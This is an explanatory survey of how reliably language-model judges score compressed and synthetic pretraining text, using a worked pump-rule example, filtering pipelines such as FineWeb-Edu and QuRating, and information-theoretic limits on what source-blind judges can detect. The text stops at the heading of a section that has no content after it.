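# How reliably language-model judges grade compressed and synthetic training text

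## Compressed training text, language-model judges, and what can be lost

Large language models learn from text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The biggest training sets now hold trillions of tokens. Much of this text is web pages more or less as people wrote them, but developers also use language models to shorten or reword those pages, or to write new text from them. Since nobody can read billions of passages, developers often have another language model grade the results. A language model prompted to score, rank, or pass or fail a text is called a judge.

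The arrangement works only if the grade falls when the text gets worse. Some damage, such as a garbled sentence, is easy to see. Other damage is harder to notice because the text still reads well, as when a safety rule loses its exception or a proof loses an essential step. How far the grades can be trusted depends on whether judges catch this second kind of damage, and whether they still catch it as the text gets shorter.

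### Why developers shorten and synthesise text

One reason to reword good web pages is to stretch the supply of training text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a "data wall" in which training sets have grown so large that dense, well-written web text is hard to find, and repeating old text helps less than adding new text would.

The other reason is density: if a summary packs the same information into fewer tokens, a model should learn more per token. DatologyAI tested this on models of one billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. The control model saw the same 10 billion tokens of good web text twice and averaged 45.5% accuracy over 14 benchmarks. A model trained on that text plus summaries of it averaged 46.7%. Cosmopedia, a corpus of textbook-style writing that a larger model produced from seed topics, reached 47.1%, though a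 figure caption in the same paper gives 46.8% for both Cosmopedia and the summaries, so there may be no difference between them. The summaries' gain of 1.2 points over the control is small, and DatologyAI sells this kind of work. A bigger limitation is that the model trained on summaries also saw the original pages and could learn from them whatever the summaries dropped, so the result is no evidence that summaries can replace their sources.

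Shorter text also takes less computation and memory to process. In the transformer, the standard design of language models, the attention mechanism compares every token with every other. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) show in *Shifting AI Efficiency From Model-Centric to Data-Centric Compression* that cutting a sequence from n tokens to m reduces the attention computation to m²/n² of what it was, and memory to m/n. Halving the length therefore leaves a quarter of the attention computation and half the memory. They argue for compression but concede that discarding tokens risks losing information, particularly when a task depends on fine detail.

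*Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its model families, lists 451.3 billion tokens of high-quality web text and the synthetic text Nvidia's models made from it, including 499.5 billion tokens of question-answer pairs, 303.6 billion of "extracted knowledge", 203.2 billion of knowledge lists and 157.6 billion of distilled passages. Other developers reuse this material, along with any systematic loss in it. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes the same 499.5 billion question-answer tokens, used twice in training and making up about 4% of the total.

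### Four operations

Developers get from a source to a shorter or newer text in four ways, and each tends to fail differently.

Deleting words is the simplest way to compress text. LLMLingua-2, a widely used tool for shortening prompts, uses a trained classifier to delete unimportant tokens at a rate the user sets, and keeps the rest in order. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telegraph English* that deletion can remove logical connectives, which leaves the next reader to guess how the remaining fragments relate. Deletion can still be useful for training data. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that shortening the code in a training set for code-summarisation models substantially reduced training compute, with summaries about as good as before, and sometimes better. The results depended on which tokens were kept as well as how many.

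Telegraphic rewriting drops the grammar and tries to keep the content. Arbuzov and colleagues built a formal version with one claim per line and about 40 symbols, including separate ones for causation, implication, "because" and "therefore". Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) went further in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, letting models mix languages, emoji and arrows into strings that people can hardly read.

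Telegraphic compression can lose important details even when it keeps signs for logic. In one legal passage, it shortened "30 calendar days" to "30D", which removed the answer to a test question about whether the deadline ran in calendar or business days. In Arbuzov and colleagues' tests, the failures clustered around dates, units, numerical relationships and conditional qualifications. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, lost 3.4 points of accuracy on main facts and 9.5 on fine details when it read the telegraphic text instead of the original. With word deletion, it lost 4.5 and 11.8 points. The comparison somewhat favors the telegraphic method, which kept 58.5% of the tokens on average, while the deletion tool kept only 50%.

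Fluent summarising produces ordinary prose that is shorter than the source. The prompt can be very simple. DatologyAI gave its summariser little more than an instruction to summarise the text and start directly, and Nvidia used a "distill" prompt to request a concise and clear passage. Of the four operations, this one makes losses hardest to notice, because a good summariser leaves no gaps in the prose where it has omitted something, as deleting a connective does.

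Generating new text from a source means changing its form, for example into question-answer pairs, lists or textbook chapters. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), the paper behind Nvidia's web corpus, includes a prompt for a list of factual information, concrete details and key concepts. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's researchers describe having a model develop mathematical web pages into textbook-style sections, with definitions and worked examples added. Such text can be longer than its source and still lose information, since a set of question-answer pairs preserves only what the questions cover. When a model writes from a topic alone, as with Cosmopedia, one can check whether the text is true but can hardly judge what it left out, because there is no source document to compare it with.

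### The compression ratio

The compression ratio is the length of the source divided by the length of the compressed text. At 4:1, the compressed text is a quarter as long as the source. Deeper compression means a higher ratio.

Papers do not all follow this convention, so their figures should be compared with care. Arbuzov and colleagues report a mean "compression ratio" of 0.585, meaning the share of tokens that survived, which is equivalent to about 1.7:1. Zhu and colleagues condensed text to 27.9% of its length, or about 3.6:1. Nvidia's totals suggest that its distilled passages were compressed about 2.9:1, if every high-quality document went through that prompt. Compression also varies widely around these averages. Individual passages in *Telegraph English* ranged from nearly 8:1 to longer than the source, because dense text sometimes grew under rules that forbade dropping anything.

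### A worked example

Take a rule of 37 words from an imagined plant manual:

> The pump may be restarted only if the pressure has fallen below 2 bar, because a restart above that level can rupture the seal. The exception is the emergency pump, whose seal is rated to 6 bar.

Three relations connect the statements in the passage: a condition on restarting, the reason for that condition, and an exception to it. Here are three compressed versions.

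- Version A: "Restart the pump when pressure is below 2 bar. The emergency pump has a 6 bar seal."
- Version B: "Restart pump only below 2 bar, else seal may rupture; except emergency pump, seal 6 bar."
- Version C: "Pump restarts depend on pressure, and seals have different ratings."

| Version | Style | Words | Ratio | Condition | Cause | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fluent | 17 | 2.2 | lost | lost | lost |
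| B | telegraphic | 16 | 2.3 | kept | kept | kept |
| C | fluent | 10 | 3.7 | lost | lost | lost |

Version B reads worst and keeps everything. Three short words do most of the work: "only", "else" and "except".

Version A states none of the three relations, which is easy to miss because it reads well and keeps all the numbers. In the source, a permitted restart implies low pressure, but Version A states the converse, that low pressure calls for a restart. It therefore doesn't rule out a restart at 4 bar, though many readers would guess the limit anyway. Version A also omits the ruptured seal and gives the emergency pump's rating without the rule to which it is an exception.

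Versions A and B have almost the same ratio, so the ratio alone does not determine what a text loses. Version C fails in a different way. It mentions that pressure matters without explaining how, so nobody could use it to run a pump.

### Logical content and lists of facts

Logical content means the relations a text asserts between its statements, such as conditions, causes, exceptions, negations and inference steps. People easily confuse it with factual content, partly because the usual tools for checking a text first break it into facts.

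Researchers call the pieces atomic facts. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes an atomic fact as a discrete unit of information drawn from a broader claim, but notes that researchers rarely define the term rigorously. Counts therefore differ between splitting methods, with one finding 20.2 claims in an average biography and another finding 32.9. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) offers a stricter approach, borrowed from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It splits a sentence until each piece states one property of a thing or one relation between two things, then represents the sentence as all those pieces joined by "and".

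Splitting a passage into statements joined by "and" can lose a rule, because "and" asserts every statement it joins. "Restart only if the pressure is low" asserts a link between restarting the pump and low pressure, without asserting that either occurs. A careless split of the pump passage produces three items: a threshold of 2 bar, a seal that can rupture, and an emergency seal rated to 6 bar. Version A contains two of the three and would score fairly well against that list, but a text could contain all three and still lack the rule. Russell's scheme can handle a cause by treating it as a relation between two events, but conditions and exceptions are harder to fit in.

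The words that carry logical content also take up little room and are often predictable, so they can look like padding. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) had Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rewrite solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. The rewrites were 3.6 times shorter. The paper lists the word "Therefore" among the "boilerplate" that was removed. Removing it may lose nothing in a proof whose order makes each step plain, but elsewhere "therefore" can be the only sign that one line follows logically from another.

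### What one quality score can mix

A judge's prompt often asks for a single number for "quality". At least four properties can sit behind that number.

Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, whatever its content. Freedom from commissions means that the text adds nothing to its source and alters nothing in it. Completeness means that the text has no omissions, that is, it leaves out nothing it should keep. The terms "commission" and "omission" come from error research, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies them to medical notes that a model writes from a recorded consultation. Training value is how much a text improves a model trained on it, as measured on tasks.

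Fluency, faithfulness and completeness can differ widely within a single text. Version C is fluent and entirely true to the source but nearly empty, while Version B has poor fluency and good completeness. Determining the training value of any of the three versions requires training a model on it and testing that model. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which inspects the data, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the resulting model, and find intrinsic evaluation comparatively underdeveloped.

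Zhu and colleagues have direct evidence that a text can be complete without being fluent. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and which researchers often use as a stand-in for naturalness. For one model, Llama-3-8B, it was 9.6 on the original passages, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on the emoji-and-arrow versions. Human readers answered fewer questions correctly from the emoji-and-arrow versions, but the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, stayed high. Filtering by naturalness would have removed these versions. The comparison used ten passages with three questions each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

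Completeness is the difficult criterion to define, because summaries are meant to leave things out. Fox and colleagues grant that a concise medical note can legitimately omit some of what came up in the consultation. Whether an omission is a fault depends on what the text is for, so a judge needs some basis for deciding what that purpose is.

Omitting qualifiers can also add a claim that the source did not make. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with the transcripts behind them and found cases where a tentative statement had been recorded as certain. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Version A similarly drops "may" and "only" from the sentence about the pump, which turns a limited permission into an order.

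### What a judge sees and returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of a language-model judge. The judge takes one or more texts, a criterion and sometimes a reference for comparison. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and may add an explanation or suggestions.

Scoring grades one text at a time, while ranking puts two or more texts in order. A pipeline that filters a corpus usually needs scores because it has to set a cut-off. A ranking doesn't supply one, since a judge can correctly rank version A above version C even though version A omits the rule. But scores with the same label can measure different things. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that used judges to grade "fluency" on one well-known set of news summaries. One paper didn't define the word, another gave its own definition, and the scales ranged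 from 1–3 to 1–100. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and conflate fluency with relevance.

For compressed text, the most consequential choice is whether the judge is given the source. A source-blind judge is given only the text under evaluation. Version A, for example, is two clean sentences about a pump, and nothing in them shows that the source included a reason or an exception. The judge can grade their fluency, but its completeness grade can only be a guess based on general knowledge of pumps.

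A source-grounded judge is given the original text as well as the compressed version. In *CLaRa* (2025), a model writes paraphrases and question-answer pairs from Wikipedia articles to train a system that compresses documents. The same model then checks its output against the article for factual consistency and coverage, and writes more questions if it finds something missing, for up to ten rounds. This can catch omissions as well as errors, but the model is grading its own output. The source also differs from a reference in the usual sense, which is a sample answer that may itself leave things out.

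A judge with access to the source can compare the text against it, but the comparison isn't easy. The judge can look up an invented claim in the source, but an omission, as Fox and colleagues put it, leaves no text to point at, so the judge has to go through the source and check whether each part survived.

### Reliability and validity

If a judge gives version A 8 out of 10 and version B 5 on every run, it is reliable, because the same text always gets the same score. A judge is valid if its scores measure what the user intends them to measure, so validity depends on the purpose. These scores look about right for fluency, but they are backwards for how much of the rule survives, and rerunning the judge would not reveal the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues give the textbook version of this distinction, in which random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity.

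*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses these terms differently. It treats "judgment validity" as one of four components of reliability, so its reliability results cover more than repeatability.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call repeatability necessary but insufficient. Their example is a judge that always picks the answer in the first position, which would be perfectly repeatable but measure nothing. Two of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this problem. Their self-agreement was 0.95 or better, but their choices between two positions departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

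Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test a judge's validity in two ways. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant property alone, and it should change after a small edit that changes that property. A judge that always returns the same verdict passes the first test perfectly and fails the second completely, so stability alone doesn't show that a judge is valid. They tested seven judges on whether a claim overreaches its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits should matter. On average, the verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that left the property alone, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered it.

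One of their edits resembles the loss in version A. It deletes the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect, so the remaining sentence claims more than the original. The verdict changed about 38% of the time. That figure is rough because it is based on 33 edits to short claims, and comparing a whole compressed passage with its source is a different task for a judge.

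## How judges score text for training sets

Running a large judge over a whole web corpus is usually too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that sorts text by American school grade, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, would cost about $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices. Developers therefore have the large judge score a sample, then train a small classifier to predict those scores, a step called distillation. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and the developers discard any text that scores below a threshold.

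### A judge, a classifier and a threshold

FineWeb-Edu came out of this kind of pipeline. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers selected the educational pages from FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages.

The developers used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value. The prompt sets a scale from 0 to 5 and adds a point for each criterion met. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even with advertisements around it. It can earn the second even if it gives only a "superficial overview" or is badly organised. The third point is for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school. The developers aimed at that level to stop the judge favouring highly technical pages,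 such as the abstracts of scientific papers. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt and adds only the language of the page.

The FineWeb developers then trained the classifier on 410,000 of the scored pages. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turns the numbers into a score. Training adjusted only the formula, so the classifier can't use distinctions that the embedding loses. A missing "except" probably wouldn't often change the list enough to affect the score, though the developers did not test this.

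They tested the classifier on the remaining 50,000 pages, using the judge's scores as the right answers. At a threshold of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the pages the judge would keep and lets in few others. This score therefore measures how well the classifier imitates Llama, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that scoring or filtering data with language models introduces biases specific to the model, and a classifier that imitates the model well will reproduce them.

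Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. The developers chose it because it best balanced performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning with performance on other tests. To check the result, they trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

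This is good evidence that the filter finds useful web pages, at least for models tested on exam questions. But the filter only had to separate good pages from worse ones on other subjects. Grading compressed text requires distinguishing a page from a damaged copy of itself, and none of these tests included such a pair. The filter also shifted the mix of topics toward education, history and politics and away from business, finance and law. Contracts and regulations are full of conditions and exceptions, so the filtered corpus may well contain fewer conditions and exceptions even before any text is compressed.

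*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies a variant of this method to German, with a newer Llama scoring 500,000 documents separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. The judge saw at most 4,096 tokens of each document, so text after that point could not affect the score. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers chose their judge by testing candidates on 100 texts, half of which they had scored by hand. The other half were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the old classifier's scores, so a candidate's result depended partly on how well it agreed with a classifier trained to imitate an earlier judge.

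A variant rubric in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) gives one point for coherence and another for readability, which includes avoiding "overly complex sentence constructions". The readability criterion is reasonable for school reading but less suitable for compressed text, because conditions and exceptions often appear in subordinate clauses. A text could gain the point by omitting those conditions and exceptions.

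### Asking for a yes, or for a preference

In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) used a method called Ask-LLM, which scores text directly with a judge instead of a classifier. They ran the judge over every example in C4, a web corpus of 184 billion tokens. This was practical because their judges were small, starting at 60 million parameters. They showed the judge each text and asked whether it contained an informative signal for pre-training a language model. An informative text should be well formatted, contain "some usable knowledge of the world" and include nothing harmful. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes", so developers can rank the corpus by score and keep the top part.

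Models trained on the selected text beat models trained on all of C4, even when the filter had rejected 90% of it. Every model trained on 524 billion tokens, so the remaining 10% was repeated about 28 times. Even the smallest judge outperformed most of the other selection methods. A model that small is unlikely to follow an argument closely, which suggests that much of the difference between good and bad web pages lies in surface features of the text.

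Ask-LLM did catch one kind of missing content. It gave lower scores to pages that contained questions without answers, which perplexity-based filters often kept. But an unanswered question is a visible gap, while version A of the pump rule has no visible gap and its two tidy sentences contain usable knowledge of the world.

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked for preferences instead of scores. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, two texts at a time and asked four separate questions:

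- which has the more polished and beautiful writing style;
- which contains more facts and trivia;
- which has more educational value, for example through clear explanations or step-by-step reasoning;
- which requires more expertise to understand.

The researchers preferred pairwise comparisons because the judge seemed better at comparing documents than at scoring them. They ranked ten documents by style themselves, and the judge's pairwise choices matched their ranking with a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for its scores on a 1–10 scale. The test was small, but its result agrees with earlier research on human graders.

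To get a score for each document from these preferences, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of contests into ratings. If texts A and B have ratings s_A and s_B, the probability that the judge prefers B is

p(B over A) = σ(s_B − s_A), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When two texts have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. The researchers collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each question, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to produce ratings that fit the judgments. It predicted over 93% of held-out judgments correctly.

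They drew documents at random instead of applying a threshold. A document's chance of being drawn was proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its rating and τ sets how strongly the rating counts. At τ = 2, the value they favoured, a document rated two points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Some lower-rated documents still get in, which helped because keeping only the top-rated ones produced models that excelled at some tasks and did poorly on others. Selecting for educational value worked best, while selecting for style did little to improve task performance.

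Of the four questions, the one about educational value comes closest to covering logical content, because it mentions step-by-step reasoning. The question about facts could favour the wrong text, since a list of thresholds and seal ratings might score higher than a passage that explains how they relate. Wettig and colleagues trained the model on excerpts of at most 512 tokens, and it rates a longer document by averaging the ratings of segments of that size. If a rule falls in one segment and its exception in another, the model rates them separately.

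*Edu-QuRating* (2026) keeps this structure but has the judge compare texts on several educational dimensions. *FIRE* (2025) uses as a baseline a version that merges the four criteria into one question for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The prompt for this baseline tells the judge to ignore the length of the texts. This removes a crude bias when the texts are ordinary web pages, but if one text were a compressed copy of the other, it would also lead the judge to disregard a useful sign that content was missing.

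Judges also filter the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that often uses example questions and answers. In *D3* (2025), the judge passes or fails each answer on its fluency, accuracy and clarity. An answer that gives a rule without its exception could meet all three criteria. The scoring prompt in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (2025) is unusual because it covers missing content. The judge must check whether a question needs additional information to be answered. That should catch a question about a missing table, but a question that has lost a condition and still has an answer would probably pass.

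### Checks on rewritten text

All these filters score a text without seeing the source it was based on. A web page that a person wrote usually has no such source, but a rewritten page does, and scoring the rewrite alone can mislead.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) demonstrates this with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The researchers had pages from 26 subject areas rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and the rewrites scored higher than the originals in every area. Some of the gain may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a page clearer. But when people applied the original rubric, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the Llama judge's. The researchers had picked the pages with the largest score gaps between original and rewrite, so 0.77 is not an estimate for the web in general. It does suggest that the Llama judge was already scoring some of these pages too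 high before any classifier was trained to imitate it.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) made rewriting web text for pre-training a recognised method. Maini and colleagues gave passages from C4 to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and asked for one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, or in question-and-answer form. For the Wikipedia style, they requested a paraphrase in high-quality English and did not mention keeping every detail. They describe rephrasing as "information maintaining", but they capped each example at 300 tokens because longer ones "often led to loss of information".

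The cap is a sensible precaution, and the pump rule is well under it. But a rule and an exception three pages later would not fit under the cap together, so splitting a document to prevent one kind of loss may cause another. Maini and colleagues also mixed the rewrites with original web text in equal parts so that their models would learn to cope with typos and messy writing. As with DatologyAI's summaries, the original text could also make up for some of what the rewrites lost.

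More recent prompts are stricter. *KItCAT* (2026) uses a prompt borrowed from earlier work, with instructions to keep the length about the same and "Do not remove any facts present in the original". These instructions don't show whether the rewriter followed them. A rewrite could also keep every fact but lose the rule that connects them, although the prompt does ask the model to preserve the meaning.

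Some developers do check the result. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *kimi K2*, a set of secondary notes on the model, its developers rephrased text instead of repeating it many times. They used prompts that varied the style and perspective, rewrote long documents chunk by chunk, and ran "semantic fidelity checks". The notes do not explain how the checks worked, and the method affects which errors they catch. A check for roughly similar meaning might well pass version A of the pump rule, which has the right subject and numbers, while a check of each relation in the source should fail it.

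*RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train small models to rephrase web pages, rewarding them for staying faithful to the original. This takes less compute than checking and discarding bad rewrites afterwards, and the smaller rewriter has only about a billion parameters. But because the rewriter learns whatever the reward measures, it also learns the reward's blind spots. Of the pipelines discussed so far, CLaRa remains the clearest example of a model explicitly checking for coverage.

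The newest large example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Kimi despite the name, presents six open models whose pre-training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Its developers chose the mix of data by predicting how models trained on it would score on benchmarks. This method gives a closer measure of training value than a judge's opinion, but it assesses whole bodies of text at once, so it would reveal a systematic loss of exceptions only if the benchmarks happened to depend on them.

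### Deleting first and smoothing afterwards

*DaMoC* (Huang, Wei and Wang, 2025) combines two of the operations described earlier, deletion and fluent rewriting, to find out quickly which of several open models would do best after fine-tuning. Instead of fine-tuning every candidate in full, the researchers shrank both the data and the models and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. The compressed text was meant for choosing a model, not as the final training set.

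The data consist of questions and answers. For each token in an answer, Huang and colleagues calculate how surprising it is, given the question and the answer so far:

s_i = perplexity(x_i | question, x_1 … x_(i−1)).

They treat surprising tokens as important and delete some of the predictable ones. Together with a similar procedure for the questions, this removes about half of the text. Logical words are often predictable, so they are at risk of being deleted.

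BERTScore, a similarity measure, then compares the compressed text with the original using numerical representations of their words. About 92% of the texts score at least 0.9 and are accepted unchanged. The other 8% go to Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a mid-sized Chinese model, along with the originals and some examples of successful compression. The model is prompted to improve the compressed text while "ensuring logical coherence and improved comprehensibility, without expanding its content". The result must stay within 10% of the compressed length. About 0.3% of texts still score too low, and the model tries again with the failed attempt as a bad example.

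Applied to the pump rule, the deletion step might leave these 16 words:

> pump restarted pressure below 2 bar, restart above rupture seal. emergency pump, seal rated 6 bar.

Words are obviously missing, so a reader would wonder how the restart and the pressure are connected, and a source-blind judge would probably mark the text down for its broken grammar. The smoothing step allows 15 to 17 words. Version A has 17: "Restart the pump when pressure is below 2 bar. The emergency pump has a 6 bar seal." It is coherent and easy to understand. It still lacks the condition, the reason and the exception, but it no longer has the broken sentences that would have prompted someone to look for them.

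The rewriter can avoid this failure because it has the original and could restore "only". Version B fits all three relations into 16 words, but it isn't fluent, and fluency is one of the prompt's requirements. BERTScore offers limited protection because a few small words contribute little to a comparison of whole texts. The smoothing also affects only the 8% of texts with the lowest similarity scores, so most of the compressed data keep their visible gaps.

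Huang and colleagues measured how the fine-tuned models performed, not which conditions or reasons survived compression. The effect of compression varied by subject. For Qwen2.5, one of the models tested, token compression alone left the score on medical questions almost unchanged, at 0.598 against 0.597, but on summaries of American legislation the score fell from 0.706 to 0.664. Lost content may explain part of that drop. But the scoring compares a model's answer with a full-length reference, so a model trained on clipped answers would lose points for writing that way even if it had learned everything. Huang and colleagues needed to know which model was best for the legislation task, and after compression it was still Qwen2.5.

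The table covers rewriters as well as judges, because some pipelines address missing content only in the instructions for rewriting.

| Pipeline | What the model or measure sees | What it has to assess or do | Any question about missing content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | text alone | educational value, 0–5 | loosely, through "superficial overview" |
| *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* | text alone | the same rubric, with the language added | loosely, as above |
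| *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* | text alone | the same scale, plus topic, format and level | loosely, as above |
| *Repetition over Diversity* | text alone, up to 4,096 tokens | coherence, information value, educational quality | none against a source |
| *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* | text alone | relevance, coherence, readability, teaching quality | none against a source |
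| *LittleLearner* | text alone | school grade level | none against a source |
| Ask-LLM (Sachdeva and colleagues) | text alone | whether the text is informative for pre-training | none |
| QuRating (Wettig and colleagues) | two texts | style, facts, educational value, expertise | none |
| *Edu-QuRating* | two texts | educational dimensions | none against a source |
| *FIRE* (baseline) | two texts | QuRating's four criteria in one question | none; length must not count |
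| *D3* | question and answer | fluency, accuracy, clarity | none |
| *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* | question alone | clarity, difficulty, need for more information | yes, whether the question lacks necessary information |
| Maini and colleagues (rewriter) | source | paraphrase in a given style | not in the Wikipedia prompt; 300-token cap to limit losses |
| *KItCAT* (rewriter) | source | paraphrase at similar length | yes, as an instruction to omit no facts |
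| Kimi K2 (*kimi K2*) | text and source | semantic fidelity | depends on how the check defines fidelity |
| *RePro* (reward) | text and source | faithfulness | depends on how the reward defines faithfulness |
| CLaRa | text and source | factual consistency and coverage | yes, coverage |
| *K2-Horizon* | whole data mixes | predicted benchmark scores | none in choosing the mix |
| DaMoC (Huang and colleagues) | text and source | similarity, then coherence at the same length | only through overall similarity |

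## What a judge can detect in principle, and how detection is measured

Most of the filters described so far score a text without access to its source. A judge working this way will probably miss some losses, however capable it is.

### Two sources, one text

Imagine a second plant manual with this passage:

> When line pressure drops below 2 bar, the operator should restart the pump. The emergency pump's seal is rated at 6 bar.

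A summariser could easily turn this into version A: "Restart the pump when pressure is below 2 bar. The emergency pump has a 6 bar seal." Only padding has gone, because the second manual never forbids a restart at higher pressure and so has no exception to lose. Version A is therefore a poor compression of the first manual and a good compression of the second. The general argument has three steps:

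1. Two sources, one with an exception and one without, can compress to the same text.
2. A source-blind judge receives only that text, so it must treat both cases alike.
3. Its verdict on completeness is therefore wrong in one of them. If it passes the text, it misses a loss, and if it fails the text, it raises a false alarm.

The pump example establishes the first step, and a simple count suggests that such collisions are common. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^40 possible 40-token texts but only 50,000^10 possible 10-token texts. Compressing at 4:1 would therefore map an average of 50,000^30 longer texts to each short one. Nearly all of the longer texts are gibberish, so the count proves nothing about sensible passages, but it does suggest that collisions become more frequent as compression increases.

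The second step holds even if the judge's scores vary from run to run. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so averaging many runs wouldn't distinguish the cases.

Damage often leaves signs in the text. Deletion can leave a mention of "the other pump" with no first pump, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from what precedes it. When Fox and colleagues built damaged medical notes for their tests, they made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and their checks accepted only 71. In most of the rejected notes, the fact survived somewhere or the text no longer read naturally.

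A judge can also compare a text with what it learned in training. Fox and colleagues gave one judge 300 medical texts without any source. About half contained an error. The judge caught 51.3% of the errors at a setting where it also flagged 10% of the correct texts. The texts had no omissions, and each error replaced a right statement with a wrong one that the judge could compare with its medical knowledge.

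Fluent rewriting weakens the objection because it removes many of the traces, as DaMoC's smoothing step does. Version A has at most a faint trace, since a careful reader might wonder why it mentions the emergency pump's seal. Background knowledge doesn't help much with specific content either. A judge may have learned that seals have pressure limits, but it can't infer that this plant sets the limit at 2 bar or exempts one pump. Source-blind judges should therefore do best on clumsy deletions in familiar subjects and worst on fluent summaries of new or specialised material.

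### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general version of this argument. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, usually in bits. Let X be the source, Y the compressed text and Z the judge's score. The notation X → Y → Z means that Z depends on X only through Y, as it does when the judge sees only the text. For any such chain, Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the data processing inequality:

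I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

Processing a text Y into a new text Z cannot add information about the source X. Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so Y and Z together are exactly as informative about X as Y alone. Z alone can't be more informative than the two together, so it can't be more informative than Y.

The same inequality covers compressing a text twice, or polishing a compressed text without looking at the original. It doesn't apply to a rewriter that sees the original, as DaMoC's does.

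Compression doesn't always lose relevant information. For example, working out which of two biased coins someone tossed requires only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Version B is nearly a sufficient statistic for the pump rule.

A made-up case shows how large the unavoidable error can be. Suppose half of the rules in a manual have an exception, and a summariser keeps the exception in four out of five of those rules and drops it without a trace in the rest. Out of 100 compressed rules, 40 contain an exception. The other 60 look complete, but ten of them have lost one. A judge's best guess for each of the 60 is that nothing is missing. That guess is wrong for ten of them, and more reasoning about the text can't reduce that number.

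Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For a yes-or-no question about the source, it states that

H₂(p) ≥ H(X|Y), where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is the error rate and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. In the example, 0.39 of the original 1 bit remains, so no source-blind judge can have an error rate below about 7.7%. The true minimum, 10%, is consistent with that bound.

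Extra information can lift the limit. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, study models trained on synthetic data, where the extra information comes from something like a fixed verifier. Their formula carries over to judging if Y is the compressed text and S is whatever else the judge has:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;S|Y).

The last term is the information S adds about the source beyond what the text provides. If S is general knowledge of pumps, the term is small for a rule specific to one plant. If S is the source itself, the term is all the information the text has lost. Random variation in the judge's answers adds nothing unless it depends on the source.

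These limits describe the most a judge could detect. Even a judge that can check the source may detect far less, and only experiments can show how often it finds a missing exception.

### The "same source?" test

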